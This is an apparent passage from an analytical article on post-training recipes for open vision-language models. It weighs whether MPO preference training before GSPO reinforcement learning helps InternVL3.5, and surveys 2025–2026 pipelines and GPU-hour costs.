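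One possible explanation is that more groups would contain both right and wrong answers after MPO. If MPO raised the success rate on a hard prompt from 5 to 10 per cent, the share of mixed groups of eight would rise from 34 to 57 per cent. But the team had already limited the GSPO prompts to those in the preference data whose stored answers were right 20 to 80 per cent of the time. At those success rates, at least 83 per cent of groups of eight are mixed, so MPO could not raise the share much. However, the stored answers may not reflect the new policy's own success rate, so some prompts could still have been too hard for it.

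MPO could also reduce malformed answers. Its training data labels solutions without a clear final answer as rejected, which trains the model to avoid them. In the earlier experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, MPO also raised the IFEval score from 52.3 to 56.4.

The *InternVL3.5* paper reports neither the share of mixed groups nor the share of malformed answers, so it doesn't test either explanation. Its scores offer little evidence that MPO boosts the gain from GSPO. One episode of GSPO added 3.7 points to the SFT model and 4.0 to the MPO model, and a difference of 0.3 is too small to be meaningful. Still, it is encouraging that GSPO helped the MPO model as much, since one might have expected a smaller gain from its higher starting score.

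The extra data could also explain part of the advantage. The preference pairs cover many questions that the filter removed from the GSPO set, while a second episode of GSPO only repeats the same prompts. Running SFT on the chosen answers before GSPO would show how much of the benefit comes from seeing more questions and how much from the preference loss.

### Limits for structured output

These benchmarks mostly require a short final answer, such as a number or a letter, after some written reasoning. None tests whether a program runs or an image looks right. Wang, Gao and colleagues also test SVG drawings, which a renderer must parse, but only with the finished models. The SFT data included SVG examples, so the drawing scores can't show what MPO or GSPO contributed.

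MPO and GSPO also differ from plain DPO and GRPO, respectively. The closest result with the plain versions is on Tülu 3, where GRPO after DPO gave the highest scores of the four combinations in the controlled comparison.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a preference stage was common in open vision-language models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, used SFT and then MPO, with no group-based stage. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes MPO after SFT, with 580,000 examples, including 30,000 ranked by people. Four months before InternVL3.5 appeared, *Skywork R1V2* (2025) had already placed MPO before reinforcement learning.

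Several recipes from 2026 go from SFT to reinforcement learning without a separate preference stage. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) and *Innovator-VL* (2026) describe this order, and *LoopVL* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward for correct answers. *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for visual reasoning, uses GSPO without a KL penalty, as InternVL3.5 did.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model trained with the same software as InternVL3.5, but its pipeline has no MPO stage. It consists of SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's token probabilities on them. The SFT data contains solutions checked by models and human experts, and the developers credit it with giving reinforcement learning a strong and stable start. InternVL3.5 used MPO for that purpose. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) combines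 distillation and reinforcement learning in a single training loop after SFT.

Some teams skip the preference stage, but that doesn't show that MPO is no longer worth 300 GPU hours. Faster reinforcement learning weakens the case for MPO somewhat. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports that generating answers faster sped up the whole reinforcement-learning pipeline by a factor of 1.7. The same speedup would cut an episode of GSPO on the 8B model from 5,500 GPU hours to about 3,200, and MPO would still gain about eight times as much per GPU hour as GSPO.

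Developers of image generators still use preference training. Wu, Yang and colleagues reviewed ten technical reports on leading systems from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that developers had settled on combining DPO and GRPO in the reinforcement-learning stage.
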